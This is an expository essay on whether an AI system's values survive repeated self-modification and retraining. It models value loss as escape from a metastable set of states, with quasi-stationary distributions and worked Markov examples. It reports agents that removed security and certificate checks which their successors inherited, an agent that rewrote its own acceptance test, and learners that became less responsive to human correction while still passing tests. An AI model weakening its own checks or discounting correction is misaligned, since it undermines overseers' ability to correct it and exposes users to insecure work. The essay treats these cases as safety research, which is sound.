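# Value stability under repeated self-modification, modelled as metastability with an escape rate

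## Repeated self-modification and the worry that errors accumulate

An AI system modifies itself when it changes the parts that govern its later behaviour, such as its source code, its stored memory or the parameters of its neural network. Developers make the same kind of change from outside when they retrain the system, or train a new model with its help, and deploy the result. Both processes can repeat, and after a thousand rounds the system in use may or may not still have the original's goals. Value stability is the survival of the original goals through these repeated changes.

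Writers on AI safety have debated since the 2000s whether self-modifying systems would keep their values, and have mostly looked for a yes or no answer. Another approach uses metastability, a concept from physics and population biology. Many things in nature are metastable, meaning that they last for a very long time and then end abruptly, at a rate an observer can estimate. A self-modifying system may keep its values and eventually lose them in the same way.

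### What happens in one round

A round is one complete self-rewrite or retraining step, from the current system to its successor. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe the system at round $t$ by its state

$$S_t = (B_t, A_t, \theta_t),$$

where $B_t$ is the computing environment it runs in, $A_t$ is everything it stores between tasks (memory, skills, tools, workflows) and $\theta_t$ is the set of model parameters. An updater looks at this state and at recent experience and generates some candidate changes. An evaluator picks one of them, $\Delta_t^{\star}$, and the system commits it:

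$$S_{t+1} = F_S(S_t, \Delta_t^{\star}).$$

The updater's draw of candidates and the evaluator's choice among them both involve chance, so two runs from the same starting state can diverge. Under this scheme, an accepted change need not be an improvement. If changes alter the updater or the evaluator, a full description of the system must include those components too.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own source code, is a working example. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that accepts a rewrite of itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a trial. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how it maintains an archive of agents that grows into a family tree. In each round the program draws one agent from the archive, and that agent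 edits its own code, usually in response to the log of a task it recently failed. The edited version then attempts a set of programming problems and can become a parent itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that, over many rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on part of SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. The score counts repaired bugs, so an edit that made the agent better at repairs but more careless about permissions would pass. Gong and colleagues make the same point about a similar agent, arguing that gains in performance do not establish that the agent is still safe.

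Retraining rounds are slower and involve more people. Anthropic uses each Claude model to help build the next one. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from nothing in February. Here "led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. At OpenAI, coding agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, twice the share in March, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). People still choose the research priorities and decide which systems to scale or deploy, so producing each new model involves human judgement as well as code and data.

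A mistake matters more in repeated self-modification than in a single conversation because the successor can inherit it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a task-solving agent and its own procedure for rewriting. The benchmark contained tasks with self-signed certificates, which are website credentials that no outside authority has vouched for. The rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on new, harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. One bad instruction is a much smaller change than the loss of a goal, but the experiment shows that an error can enter in one round and persist after the conditions that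 produced it are gone.

### The argument that an agent will protect its goals

Goal preservation means that a successor has the same goals as the system it came from, by some stated test. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives the classic argument that a capable agent would try to preserve its own goals. Such an agent chooses actions by predicting their results and scoring those results against its present goal. Rewriting itself is one of those actions, and an unusually important one because it affects everything the agent does afterwards. If a rewrite replaced the goal, the successor would work towards something else, and the present goal would probably fare worse. The agent would therefore reject the rewrite, because it scores the results by its present goal.

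In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk on the paper, Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. A mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, might give it the goal of burning them. By the agent's original values, this would be about the worst change it could undergo, worse than becoming less competent, because the new version would work against the old one's aims. Omohundro allowed some exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to the contents of its own goal register. Storing the goal might take so many resources that deleting seldom-used parts is worthwhile. Or an agent in a conflict might gain by adding a taste for retribution and letting its opponent see it, which makes the threat credible. Omohundro thought the first two unlikely in practice and the last more interesting.

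These arguments concern an agent's motive to preserve its goals, but an agent with that motive can still change them by mistake. Omohundro was clear that the dangerous case is a rewrite that subtly alters the goal while the agent is trying to do something else, such as speed up an algorithm. The talk therefore describes self-modification as a sensitive act, which gives an agent reason to model itself in detail and write down its goals explicitly before it changes anything.

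The argument fits present systems only loosely. A neural network's parameters contain no separate, labelled goal that an engineer could copy unchanged into the next version. In retraining, the developer and the training algorithm decide what changes, and the model's own preferences may have no influence. Later formal work has specified which kinds of agent would choose to keep their goals, but even such an agent can be wrong about what a rewrite will do.

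### How small risks compound

Suppose that each round carries a chance $p$ of destroying the original goals, the same every time and independent of what happened before. The goals survive one round with probability $1-p$, and they survive $n$ rounds with probability

$$P(\text{survival}) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

With $p = 0.001$, the goals have a 99.9% chance of surviving a single round. The chance that they survive falls to about 90% after 100 rounds, 50% after 693, 37% after 1,000, and below 1% after 5,000.

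| Chance of failure per round | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | After 1 million rounds | After 1 billion rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 10 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 90% |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a research programme on this difficulty. In his 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he announced a paper, written with Marcello Herreshoff, on agents that approve building successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals. In the discussion below the post, he described the aim as "a billion successive self-modifications with no significant statistically independent chance of critical failure".

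The word "independent" carries most of the weight in that sentence. Yudkowsky was not asking for certainty. Imagine that the whole scheme rests on a shared assumption which is false with probability $q$, and that each round also adds its own separate risk $p$. If a false assumption ruins everything, survival has probability

$$(1-q)(1-p)^n.$$

With a shared risk of $q = 0.05$ and a separate risk in each round of $p = 0$, the goals survive with probability 95%, whether the system rewrites itself once or a billion times, because the shared risk applies only once. With $q = 0$ and $p = 0.001$, the scheme is far safer at first but almost sure to fail within 10,000 rounds, because the separate risk compounds.

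Checking a proposed rewrite on a sample of test problems leaves some chance that a harmful one slips through, and the system takes that chance again in every round. If one proposal in a hundred is harmful and the test misses one harmful proposal in ten, then $p$ is 0.001, the case worked out above. To have a 90% chance of surviving a billion rounds, the system would need a $p$ of about one in ten billion, and an engineer would need some thirty billion independent trials without a failure to have good evidence of a risk that low. By contrast, a mathematical proof's conclusion is true if its axioms are true, so a long series of proofs from the same axioms adds no new risk at each step. Yudkowsky therefore suggested that something like proof might suit the rewrites that could damage a system's goals, at least while the rewriting happens inside the predictable environment of a computer chip.

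The self-modifying systems of 2026 rely on tests instead of proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its edits, and so do the laboratories that retrain large models. The size of $p$, the risk at each step, therefore matters in practice, as does whether $p$ stays the same from step to step. Participants in the 2013 discussion had already questioned a fixed $p$, proposing that the risk might shrink with each step or that later steps might offset it.

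### Hazard and metastability

The compounding formula gives each round the same risk, whatever the earlier rounds did to the system. Real errors may not work that way. If a system's goals shift in the same direction every round, by one hundredth of the distance to the point where they no longer count as the original ones, it is safe for 99 rounds and certain to fail in the hundredth. A system with an independent 1% risk per round also lasts 100 rounds on average, but it may fail in the third round or the four-hundredth. An auditor who saw no failure in the first 50 rounds would have some evidence about the risk per round if the risk were independent, but would be badly misled if the goals were drifting steadily.

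The quantity that separates these cases is the hazard: the chance of failing in a given round, for a system that has not failed yet. Writing $h_k$ for the hazard in round $k$, the chance of surviving $n$ rounds is

$$(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n).$$

This holds for any pattern of failure, because each $h_k$ is conditional on surviving the earlier rounds. The simple formula is the special case in which every $h_k$ equals $p$. In the steadily shifting system, the hazard is zero for 99 rounds and then jumps to one. Human mortality lies between these two cases, with a hazard that rises through adult life.

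Some systems have a nearly constant hazard even though their internal condition changes all the time. For example, the size of a deer herd on an island is a random process, meaning a quantity that changes over time partly by chance, in this case through births, deaths and hard winters. A small herd has plenty of food and tends to grow, while some deer in a large herd starve, so the size hovers around what the island can feed. A long enough run of bad years can still kill every deer, after which the herd cannot recover. Extinction is certain in the very long run, but the herd might stay about the same size for thousands of years before then.

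Suppose the herd started with twenty animals. Its yearly chance of extinction is high at first, because one bad winter could kill them all. If it survives, it grows to its usual size within a few decades, and by then its state no longer depends on whether it started with twenty animals or two hundred. Its size still varies a little from year to year, but the probability of each size, given that the herd still exists, no longer changes, so the yearly chance of extinction stops changing too. If that chance is one in 10,000, the herd will last another 10,000 years on average, and if it survives 5,000 of them, it will still last another 10,000 on average.

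A system is metastable when it settles down within some set of states much faster than it leaves that set. The herd takes decades to settle and millennia to die out. Its hazard of extinction settles to a constant, which is called the escape rate. In the AI version, the state of the system takes the place of the herd's size, a round takes the place of a year, and the value-preserving set takes the place of the living herd. This set contains the system states whose goals count, by a stated test, as the original ones. Extinction corresponds to the system's first departure from the set, although a developer might be able to restore the system, whereas extinction is permanent.

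In this model, Omohundro and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. An agent's reasons to protect its goals would push the system back towards where it was, as plentiful food helps a small herd recover. The risk that remains in each round of self-modification would work against this, like a run of bad winters. A system can have both, and how long its values last depends on their relative strength.

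An escape rate distinguishes between systems that the words "stable" and "unstable" group together. If "stable" means that the original goals can never be lost, hardly any process involving chance qualifies, and "unstable" covers both a system that loses its goals after a hundred rounds on average and one that takes a hundred million. The probability that the original goals survive 1,000 rounds is about 0.004% for the first system and 99.999% for the second. Combined with how often a system is modified, the rate also gives the expected time until the goals are lost. At a rate of one in 1,000 per round, that is 250 years for a system its developer retrains four times a year, and about six weeks for an agent that rewrites itself every hour. Developers can also compare two safeguards by how much each lowers the rate, even when neither brings it to zero.

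These uses depend on there being a constant escape rate. A herd on a slowly sinking island has no constant hazard, so its record over the past century is a poor guide to the next. Self-improving systems may not have a constant escape rate either, because they gain abilities and some of them rewrite the procedure that produces the next rewrite. We therefore need to know whether a repeatedly rewritten system settles among states that keep its original values much faster than it leaves them, and whether anyone could measure the rate of leaving before the values are lost.

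## Modelling value loss as escape from a set of states

To calculate an escape rate, we need a description of the system's state, a rule for how that state changes in one round of self-modification, and a set of states that count as keeping the original values. The rate comes from an eigenvalue of a matrix. Mathematicians developed this theory to study animal populations and molecules, and their theorems give conditions under which a constant rate exists.

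### The state of the system

The model treats repeated self-modification as a Markov process, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. The state therefore has to include everything that changes between rounds and affects later ones. For an AI system, that means its weights, code and memory, its learning rule, and the rule that accepts or rejects edits. Suppose two coding agents have the same weights and task code, but one has rewritten its acceptance test to skip the security checks. They behave alike today, but the one that rewrote its test is more likely to go wrong in the next round. If the state omitted the acceptance test, it would be the same for both agents despite this difference.

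In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study when edits that raise an agent's utility destroy its ability to learn from limited data, a conflict they call the utility-learning tension. They divide a learner's state into its update rule, its representation (the family of functions it can learn), its architecture, its computing substrate, and a filter that selects and approves edits. None of these five parts contains the agent's goals, because they treat utility as a separate quantity that the agent uses to judge edits. Their later list, in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), suits value loss better because it includes the interface that determines what the learner treats as reward. The other four parts are the hypotheses the learner can represent, its update rule, its procedure for accepting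 edits, and its memory.

Anything that stays fixed can be left out of the state and built into the rule for the next round. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes this distinction for Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In Schmidhuber's design, the program and the proof searcher are both part of the state, since a rewrite can change either. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the state is the agents' code and the archive of earlier variants, while the language model that the agents call stays frozen. Because this state describes a whole population of agents, a test for value loss has to specify whether one bad agent in an archive of hundreds counts.

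*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) defines self-modification in a way that excludes changes made to a model by an external trainer. The mathematics covers both self-modification and external retraining, but retraining is harder to describe because the next model depends on the training data, the pipeline and the developer's decisions. The state must include these factors, or they must follow the same pattern in every round.

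### The transition kernel

In the scheme of Gong and colleagues, chance affects both the edits that the updater proposes and the one that the evaluator picks. Averaging over these and other sources of chance, such as the data available at the time, gives the transition kernel, the probability of each next state $y$ from the current state $x$:

$$P(x,y) = \Pr(S_{t+1} = y \mid S_t = x).$$

With finitely many states, $P$ is a matrix whose rows each sum to one. Neural network weights vary almost continuously, so the sums below become integrals for them.

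An acceptance test changes the kernel directly. If the updater proposes $y$ with probability $g(x,y)$ and the test accepts that proposal with probability $a(x,y)$, then

$$P(x,y) = g(x,y)\,a(x,y) \quad \text{for } y \neq x.$$

The remaining probability stays on $x$, because a rejected proposal leaves the system as it was.

The basic theory uses the same kernel in every round. A fixed kernel can still represent a system that weakens its own acceptance test and so becomes more likely to make bad edits later, because the test is part of the state. The assumption fails when something outside the state changes, for example when a developer starts training on a new kind of data.

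*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) applies a two-state kernel to a language model that repeatedly revises its answer to a problem, where the answer is either correct or incorrect. Suppose each revision spoils a correct answer with probability 0.05 and repairs an incorrect one with probability 0.15. The probability that the answer is correct then approaches 75%, whatever the starting answer, and its distance from 75% is multiplied by $1 - 0.05 - 0.15 = 0.8$ with each revision. That is a good result if only the final answer matters. With values, the first loss matters too, because an agent with altered goals may act on them or use its next rewrite to protect them. In this example, an answer that starts correct first becomes incorrect after only 20 revisions on average.

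### The value-preserving set and its margin

Let $A$ be the value-preserving set. The exit time is the number of rounds until the system first leaves it:

$$T = \min\{\, n \geq 1 : S_n \notin A \,\}.$$

Defining $A$ requires a test for which states belong to it. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for safeguarding recursive self-improvement, contains one. It requires a Goal Drift Index to stay below a learned threshold throughout the improvement cycles, and a second score, for respecting explicit constraints, to stay at or near one. If $A$ is the set of all states that meet both requirements, an engineer could record the exit time. A stricter threshold makes $A$ smaller and usually raises the escape rate, so an escape rate means little unless the test used to define $A$ is also stated.

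Using only behavioural tests to define $A$ can also include the wrong states. Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a learner that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, but gives the corrections less weight as it repeatedly edits itself. It still performs well and looks obedient on familiar tests, but the same amount of correction now changes it less. If responding to correction was one of its original values, the learner has left $A$ while still passing those tests. They suggest also giving a system a set of corrections and measuring how much it changes. Whether any test can identify the right set is a harder question, discussed under the model's limits.

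A sharp threshold can also lead to overcounting escapes. Suppose the drift index must stay below 0.20 and one system hovers around 0.19. Measurement noise and harmless edits will carry it over the line and back many times, and a naive count would record dozens of escapes even though its goals hardly changed. Physicists who study metastable matter have the same problem. In *Metastable states, quasi-stationary distributions and soft measures*, Bianchi and Gaudillière (2011) explain that a system that has only just left a set is about as likely to return as to move on. They therefore start a random timer whenever the system leaves, and count a "true escape" only if the timer rings before the system returns.

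For an AI system, a monitor could declare the values lost with probability one in ten in each round that the system spends outside the threshold. Most excursions of one or two rounds would then go uncounted. A fixed limit of ten rounds would work similarly, but the state would have to include a counter, which the random timer doesn't need because it is memoryless. Another solution is to define separate core sets with a gap between them, as Di Gesù, Lelièvre and colleagues (2016) discuss in *Jump Markov models and transition state theory*. If the safe core lies below 0.20 and the lost region above 0.30, a system at 0.25 keeps the label of whichever region it visited last.

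The simplest version puts the doubtful states inside $A$ and counts the values as lost only when the system goes beyond them. With any margin, a system with altered goals could do damage before it counts as having escaped. A developer might reasonably estimate the escape rate with a margin and still shut the system down when it first enters the doubtful states.

### The quasi-stationary distribution

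Let $Q$ be the kernel restricted to $A$: the matrix $P$ with every row and column outside $A$ deleted. Its rows can sum to less than one, and the shortfall in row $x$,

$$e(x) = 1 - \sum_{y \in A} Q(x,y),$$

is the probability of leaving $A$ in the next round from state $x$. If the row vector $\mu$ lists the probabilities of the starting states, then $\mu Q^n$ lists the probabilities of being in each state after $n$ rounds with no exit. Its entries add up to the probability that no exit has happened, $\Pr(T > n)$.

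As the rounds pass, the total in $\mu Q^n$ falls, and usually the proportions change as well, because the dangerous states lose more probability than the safe ones. A quasi-stationary distribution $v$ is a starting distribution whose proportions do not change:

$$vQ = \lambda v, \qquad \sum_{x \in A} v(x) = 1, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

If a million copies of a system are spread over $A$ in these proportions, after one round about $\lambda$ million are still in $A$, in the same proportions, and the rest have left.

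The exit law takes two lines to derive. Multiplying by $Q$ again gives $vQ^2 = \lambda vQ = \lambda^2 v$, and after $n$ multiplications $vQ^n = \lambda^n v$. The entries of $v$ sum to one, so

$$\Pr\nolimits_v(\text{no exit by round } n) = \lambda^n.$$

This is the geometric distribution, which Fernandez, Manzo and colleagues (2024) state in the same discrete form in *Quasi-stationary distributions of non-absorbing Markov chains*. The hazard in round $n+1$ is

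$$\frac{\lambda^n - \lambda^{n+1}}{\lambda^n} = 1 - \lambda$$

for every $n$. This constant is the escape rate, and the mean exit time is $1/(1-\lambda)$ rounds.

Méléard and Villemonais (2011), in *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes*, prove the law in a way that explains why the hazard stays constant while the system keeps changing. A system that starts from $v$ and survives $m$ rounds has distribution $v$ again. Its chance of surviving another $n$ rounds is therefore the same as a new system's, so

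$$\Pr\nolimits_v(T > m+n) = \Pr\nolimits_v(T > m)\,\Pr\nolimits_v(T > n).$$

Only a geometric law has this property (or an exponential one, if time is continuous).

Summing both sides of $vQ = \lambda v$ gives another useful identity:

$$1 - \lambda = \sum_{x \in A} v(x)\,e(x).$$

The escape rate is the average of the states' exit probabilities, weighted by how often a surviving system occupies each state. If the system occupies a state in one round out of a thousand and has a 10% chance of exit from it, that state contributes as much to the escape rate as one the system occupies in every round with a 0.01% chance of exit.

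For a system that starts from $v$, the exit time also carries no information about where the system goes. The probability of leaving in round $n$ and landing in a particular outside state $y$ is

$$\lambda^{n-1} \sum_{x \in A} v(x) P(x,y),$$

a product of one factor that depends only on $n$ and another that depends only on $y$. Di Gesù and colleagues give the corresponding result for molecules. If the model held for an AI system, learning that its values had lasted ten rounds or ten thousand would not help anyone guess what had replaced them.

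A continuous-time model suits a system that changes at irregular moments or in steps too small to be worth counting. A matrix of transition rates, $L$, replaces $Q$. The quasi-stationary distribution satisfies $vL = -\theta v$, and the probability of no exit by time $t$ is $e^{-\theta t}$. If one unit of time is one round, then $\theta = -\ln \lambda$, which is close to $1 - \lambda$ when the rate is small.

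### When a set is metastable

A real system starts in one particular state, so it needs time to approach $v$. Let $\lambda_2$ be the eigenvalue of $Q$ with the next largest absolute value after $\lambda$. With each round, the difference between the distribution of surviving systems and $v$ eventually shrinks by a factor of about $|\lambda_2|/\lambda$. The relaxation time is the number of rounds in which it shrinks by a factor of $e$, about 2.7:

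$$t_{\text{relax}} = \frac{1}{\ln(\lambda/|\lambda_2|)}.$$

The set $A$ is metastable when relaxation is much faster than exit:

$$t_{\text{relax}} \ll \frac{1}{1-\lambda}.$$

Di Gesù and colleagues state the criterion in continuous time as $1/\theta_1 \gg 1/(\theta_2 - \theta_1)$, where $\theta_1$ is the escape rate and $\theta_2$ is the next decay rate. They also show that once a system has stayed in the set for a time $t$, treating it as if it had started from $v$ gives an error of at most $Ce^{-(\theta_2-\theta_1)t}$ in predicting when and where it will leave, where $C$ depends on the state it actually started from.

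Méléard and Villemonais show numerically what happens when the criterion fails. In their first model, a population of between 1 and 100 animals grows and shrinks at random until a catastrophe kills all of it. The population approaches its quasi-stationary distribution at a rate of 0.098 per unit of time, whatever the rate of catastrophes. They treat the population as close to that distribution once the probability of every population size is within 0.05 of its quasi-stationary value.

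| Rate of catastrophe | Probability of still being alive when close to the quasi-stationary distribution |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | almost 1 |
| 0.098 | about 0.05 |
| 0.5 | less than 0.0000003 |

A quasi-stationary distribution exists in all three cases, but with a catastrophe rate of 0.5 practically no population lives long enough to reach it.

Their second model has no catastrophes. Each animal dies at rate 1 and reproduces at a fixed birth rate, again with at most 100 animals. With a birth rate of 0.9, the extinction rate is 0.100 and the population settles at about the same rate, 0.102, so it is not metastable. With a birth rate of 1.1, the population settles at almost the same rate as before, 0.103, but the extinction rate is 0.0000584, about 1,700 times lower. A modest shift in the balance between growth and decline thus greatly changed the escape rate. If self-modifying systems behave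 like this, a small improvement in how well they correct errors could make their values last far longer, and a small deterioration could make them last a far shorter time.

A system can stay in a set of states for different reasons. Lelièvre (2012), in *Two mathematical tools to analyze metastable stochastic processes*, distinguishes energetic barriers from entropic ones. An energetic barrier is like a hill around a valley. The system keeps sliding back and needs an unusual run of pushes to get over. An entropic barrier is like a narrow corridor between two large rooms. Nothing pushes the system back, but it takes a long time to find the way out. Values might last because training or repair keeps correcting departures from them, or because very few of the possible edits would change them. The escape rate could be the same in both cases, but an updater that searched more widely might get past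 an entropic barrier sooner without being any better at crossing an energetic one.

### A worked example

Suppose a self-modifying system has three possible states. It is firm when it passes the test for its original values comfortably, strained when it passes only narrowly, and lost when it fails. In each round it moves with these probabilities:

| From | To firm | To strained | To lost |
|---|---|---|---|
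| Firm | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Strained | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The numbers are invented, but they could describe an agent that rarely makes a dubious edit, usually repairs it within a few rounds, and occasionally makes it worse. The value-preserving set contains the firm and strained states, so

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.98 & 0.02 \\ 0.30 & 0.69 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues solve $(0.98-\lambda)(0.69-\lambda) - 0.02 \times 0.30 = 0$, or

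$$\lambda^2 - 1.67\lambda + 0.6702 = 0.$$

The solutions are $\lambda = 0.99939$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.67061$.

To find $v$, take the first column of $vQ = \lambda v$:

$$0.98\,v_{\text{firm}} + 0.30\,v_{\text{strained}} = 0.99939\,v_{\text{firm}}.$$

So $v_{\text{strained}}$ is about 0.065 times $v_{\text{firm}}$, and since the two entries sum to one, $v = (0.939, 0.061)$. A system that has survived for a while is strained about 6% of the time. Only a strained system can be lost, with probability 0.01 per round, so the escape rate is $0.061 \times 0.01 = 0.00061$ per round. This agrees with $1 - \lambda$.

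The mean exit time is about 1,650 rounds, and the probability of surviving 1,000 rounds is $0.99939^{1000}$, or about 54%. The relaxation time is $1/\ln(0.99939/0.67061)$, or about 2.5 rounds. The system settles several hundred times faster than it leaves the set, so the set is clearly metastable.

In the example, the margin keeps recoverable strain from being counted as loss. If the strained state counted as lost, the system would leave $A$ with probability 0.02 per round and last 50 rounds on average. But in 30 cases out of 31, a strained system recovers before it is lost, so counting strain as loss would overstate the rate of real loss by a factor of about 33.

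For any system of this form, let $s$ be the probability that a firm system becomes strained, $r$ the probability that a strained one recovers, and $\ell$ the probability that a strained one is lost. Starting from firm, the mean exit time is

$$\frac{s + r + \ell}{s\,\ell}.$$

With the numbers above, the mean time to value loss is exactly 1,650 rounds. Without recovery it would be 150, so the ability to repair dubious edits makes the values last eleven times as long on average. Doubling the recovery probability to 0.60 would raise the mean to 3,150 rounds. Halving the probability of becoming strained would raise it to 3,200, and halving the probability that a strained system is lost would raise it to 3,250. Since these improvements have such similar effects, a developer could compare them by cost.

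### Whether a quasi-stationary distribution exists

With finitely many states, $v$ exists and is unique if the system can get from any state in $A$ to any other without leaving $A$, and is not locked into a regular cycle. This means that some power of $Q$ has only positive entries. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, $Q$ then has a single largest eigenvalue with a positive eigenvector, and the distribution of surviving systems approaches $v$ from every starting state. The worked example meets the condition because firm and strained systems can each turn into the other.

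Irreversible edits can break this condition. Wang and colleagues give the example of a learner that fits polynomials to data and raises their degree by one whenever this improves its utility. It never lowers the degree, so it cannot return to an earlier state. If the degree has a cap, the learner may eventually settle there. Without a cap, the degree may keep growing forever, and the learner may then have no quasi-stationary distribution to approach.

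A constant hazard does not prove that a system has settled. Méléard and Villemonais describe a particle that moves at random over the positive whole numbers and dies at the same rate wherever it is, so its hazard is constant from the start. But the probable position of a surviving particle keeps spreading over larger and larger numbers, so the particle has no quasi-stationary distribution. An AI system whose abilities grow without limit could resemble this particle. Its past hazard would reliably predict its future hazard only if the new states were as safe as the old ones.

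Other infinite systems have more than one quasi-stationary distribution. The survey shows that a population whose animals reproduce and die independently, and die faster than they reproduce, has infinitely many, each with its own extinction rate. The long-run extinction rate can then depend on the population's starting distribution.

Champagnat and Villemonais (2014), in *Exponential convergence to quasi-stationary distribution and Q-process*, found the exact conditions for every starting distribution to lead to the same $v$ at a uniform exponential speed. They work in continuous time with very general sets of states, and require a reference distribution $\nu$ with two properties:

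- After some fixed time $t_0$, the surviving systems from every starting state have a distribution that is at least $c_1\nu$, for some $c_1 > 0$. Survivors with different histories therefore overlap.
- At every later time, a system started from $\nu$ has at least $c_2$ times the survival probability of a system started from any other state, for some $c_2 > 0$. No starting state is incomparably safer than $\nu$.

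The distance from $v$ at time $t$ is then at most

$$2(1 - c_1c_2)^{\lfloor t/t_0 \rfloor},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If $c_1c_2 = 0.5$ and $t_0$ is ten days, the distance is below 0.002 after 100 days. For a self-modifying system, the overlap condition is the more doubtful of the two. It would fail if an early choice of architecture or training method constrained every later version, because two surviving systems with different early choices would never come to resemble each other.

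### What a low escape rate leaves open

The escape rate describes a system that has already settled, and the hazard in the first few rounds can be very different. In the worked example it depends on whether the system starts firm or strained:

| Round | Hazard if it starts firm | Hazard if it starts strained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.49% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.26% |
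| 10 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 20 | 0.06% | 0.06% |

By round 20 the two hazards agree to two decimal places, but the early difference permanently affects the survival probability. Champagnat and Villemonais measure this effect with a function $\eta$, the long-run survival probability from a given state divided by the survival probability from $v$. Here $\eta$ is 1.002 for a firm start and 0.971 for a strained one. The probability of surviving 1,000 rounds is therefore 54.6% from a firm start and 52.9% from a strained one. The gap is small because most strained systems recover.

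The gap can be much larger. When the birth rate is 1.1 in the animal model, the long-run extinction rate is tiny, but a population that starts with a single animal has only about a 9% chance of surviving until it comes close to its quasi-stationary distribution. Starting with ten animals raises the chance to about 61%. Bianchi and Gaudillière prove a general version for metastable processes that are reversible, meaning that in equilibrium each transition happens as often as its reverse. If $\pi$ is the probability of leaving before the process settles, the chance of surviving to a later time $t$ is close to $(1-\pi)e^{-\theta t}$. Self-modification is unlikely to be reversible, so their error bounds may not carry over. The worked example, which doesn't depend on their theorem, also shows the split between early failure and a slow, steady risk. A newly trained system whose goals are barely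 established could have both a high $\pi$ and a low escape rate.

A falling hazard also has more than one possible cause. Death rates level off at very old ages in people and fruit flies, and *Quasistationary distributions for one-dimensional diffusions with killing* attributes this to convergence to a quasi-stationary distribution. A rival explanation is that frail individuals die early, so the survivors are hardier. The same selection could occur among AI systems. If half of them had a fixed hazard of 1% per round and half had 0.01%, the average hazard among survivors would fall from about 0.5% to nearly 0.01% within 1,000 rounds, though no individual system had become safer.

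A low escape rate also does not make the original values good. If Omohundro's agent had started out wanting to burn books, the value-preserving set would contain the states in which it still wanted to, and a low rate would mean that it kept wanting to for a long time. Wang and colleagues (2026) worry about systems that become unable to learn from correction, and this inability could give those systems very low escape rates. If a system had flawed goals, a developer would want deliberate correction to move it out of $A$ easily and accidental changes to do so only rarely.

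## Finding long-lived value states with transfer operators

The worked example started from three named states, two of which formed the value-preserving set. A real system has far too many states to list, and a test for the original values might draw the boundary of $A$ through a group of states that the system moves among freely. With transfer operators, we can find long-lived sets from the system's motion without deciding beforehand where they are. Froyland and Stancevic (2011), in *Metastability, Lyapunov exponents, escape rates, and topological entropy in random dynamical systems*, list applications to molecules, asteroids, ocean eddies and vortices in the stratosphere.

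### The transfer operator and the Koopman operator

With finitely many states, applying the transfer operator means multiplying by the transition matrix $P$. If the row vector $\mu$ holds the probabilities of the states now, $\mu P$ holds their probabilities one round later. *Entropic transfer operators* (2022) defines the operator, also called the Perron–Frobenius operator, more generally as the map that pushes a distribution forward under the dynamics. This definition also covers infinitely many states.

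The operator is linear even when the rule for a single system is not. If half of a population starts from one distribution and half from another, the next distribution is an equal mixture of the two results. *Convergence of Markov Chains for Constant Step-size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) uses this fact for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a neural network, which adjusts the weights in small steps using random samples of data. With a constant step size, the weights form a Markov chain, so their probability distribution evolves linearly even if each update is a complicated function of the weights.

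The Koopman operator is the same matrix applied from the other side. It takes an observable $g$, which assigns a number to every state, and returns the expected value of that number one round later:

$$(Pg)(x) = \sum_y P(x,y)\,g(y).$$

If $g$ is 1 for the lost state and 0 for the others, $Pg$ is the probability of being lost in the next round, which is 0 from firm and 0.01 from strained. The two operators are adjoint, meaning that

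$$(\mu P)g = \mu(Pg).$$

Moving the distribution forward and then averaging $g$ gives the same answer as averaging the forecast of $g$ over the current distribution. When the two operators are finite matrices, they therefore have the same eigenvalues, and a researcher can use whichever is easier to measure. For AI systems, the Koopman operator is usually easier because researchers with access to the system can record its test scores after each round, while a distribution over billions of weights is too large to write down.

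### Eigenvalues close to 1

Suppose that developers sometimes notice a lost system and repair it, so that it moves from lost to strained with probability 0.001 per round. With the states in the order firm, strained, lost, the full matrix is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.98 & 0.02 & 0 \\ 0.30 & 0.69 & 0.01 \\ 0 & 0.001 & 0.999 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1, 0.9984 and 0.6706. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to the stationary distribution, which the operator leaves unchanged: 57.7% firm, 3.8% strained and 38.5% lost. The row eigenvector for 0.9984 is

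$$f = (0.942,\ 0.058,\ -1).$$

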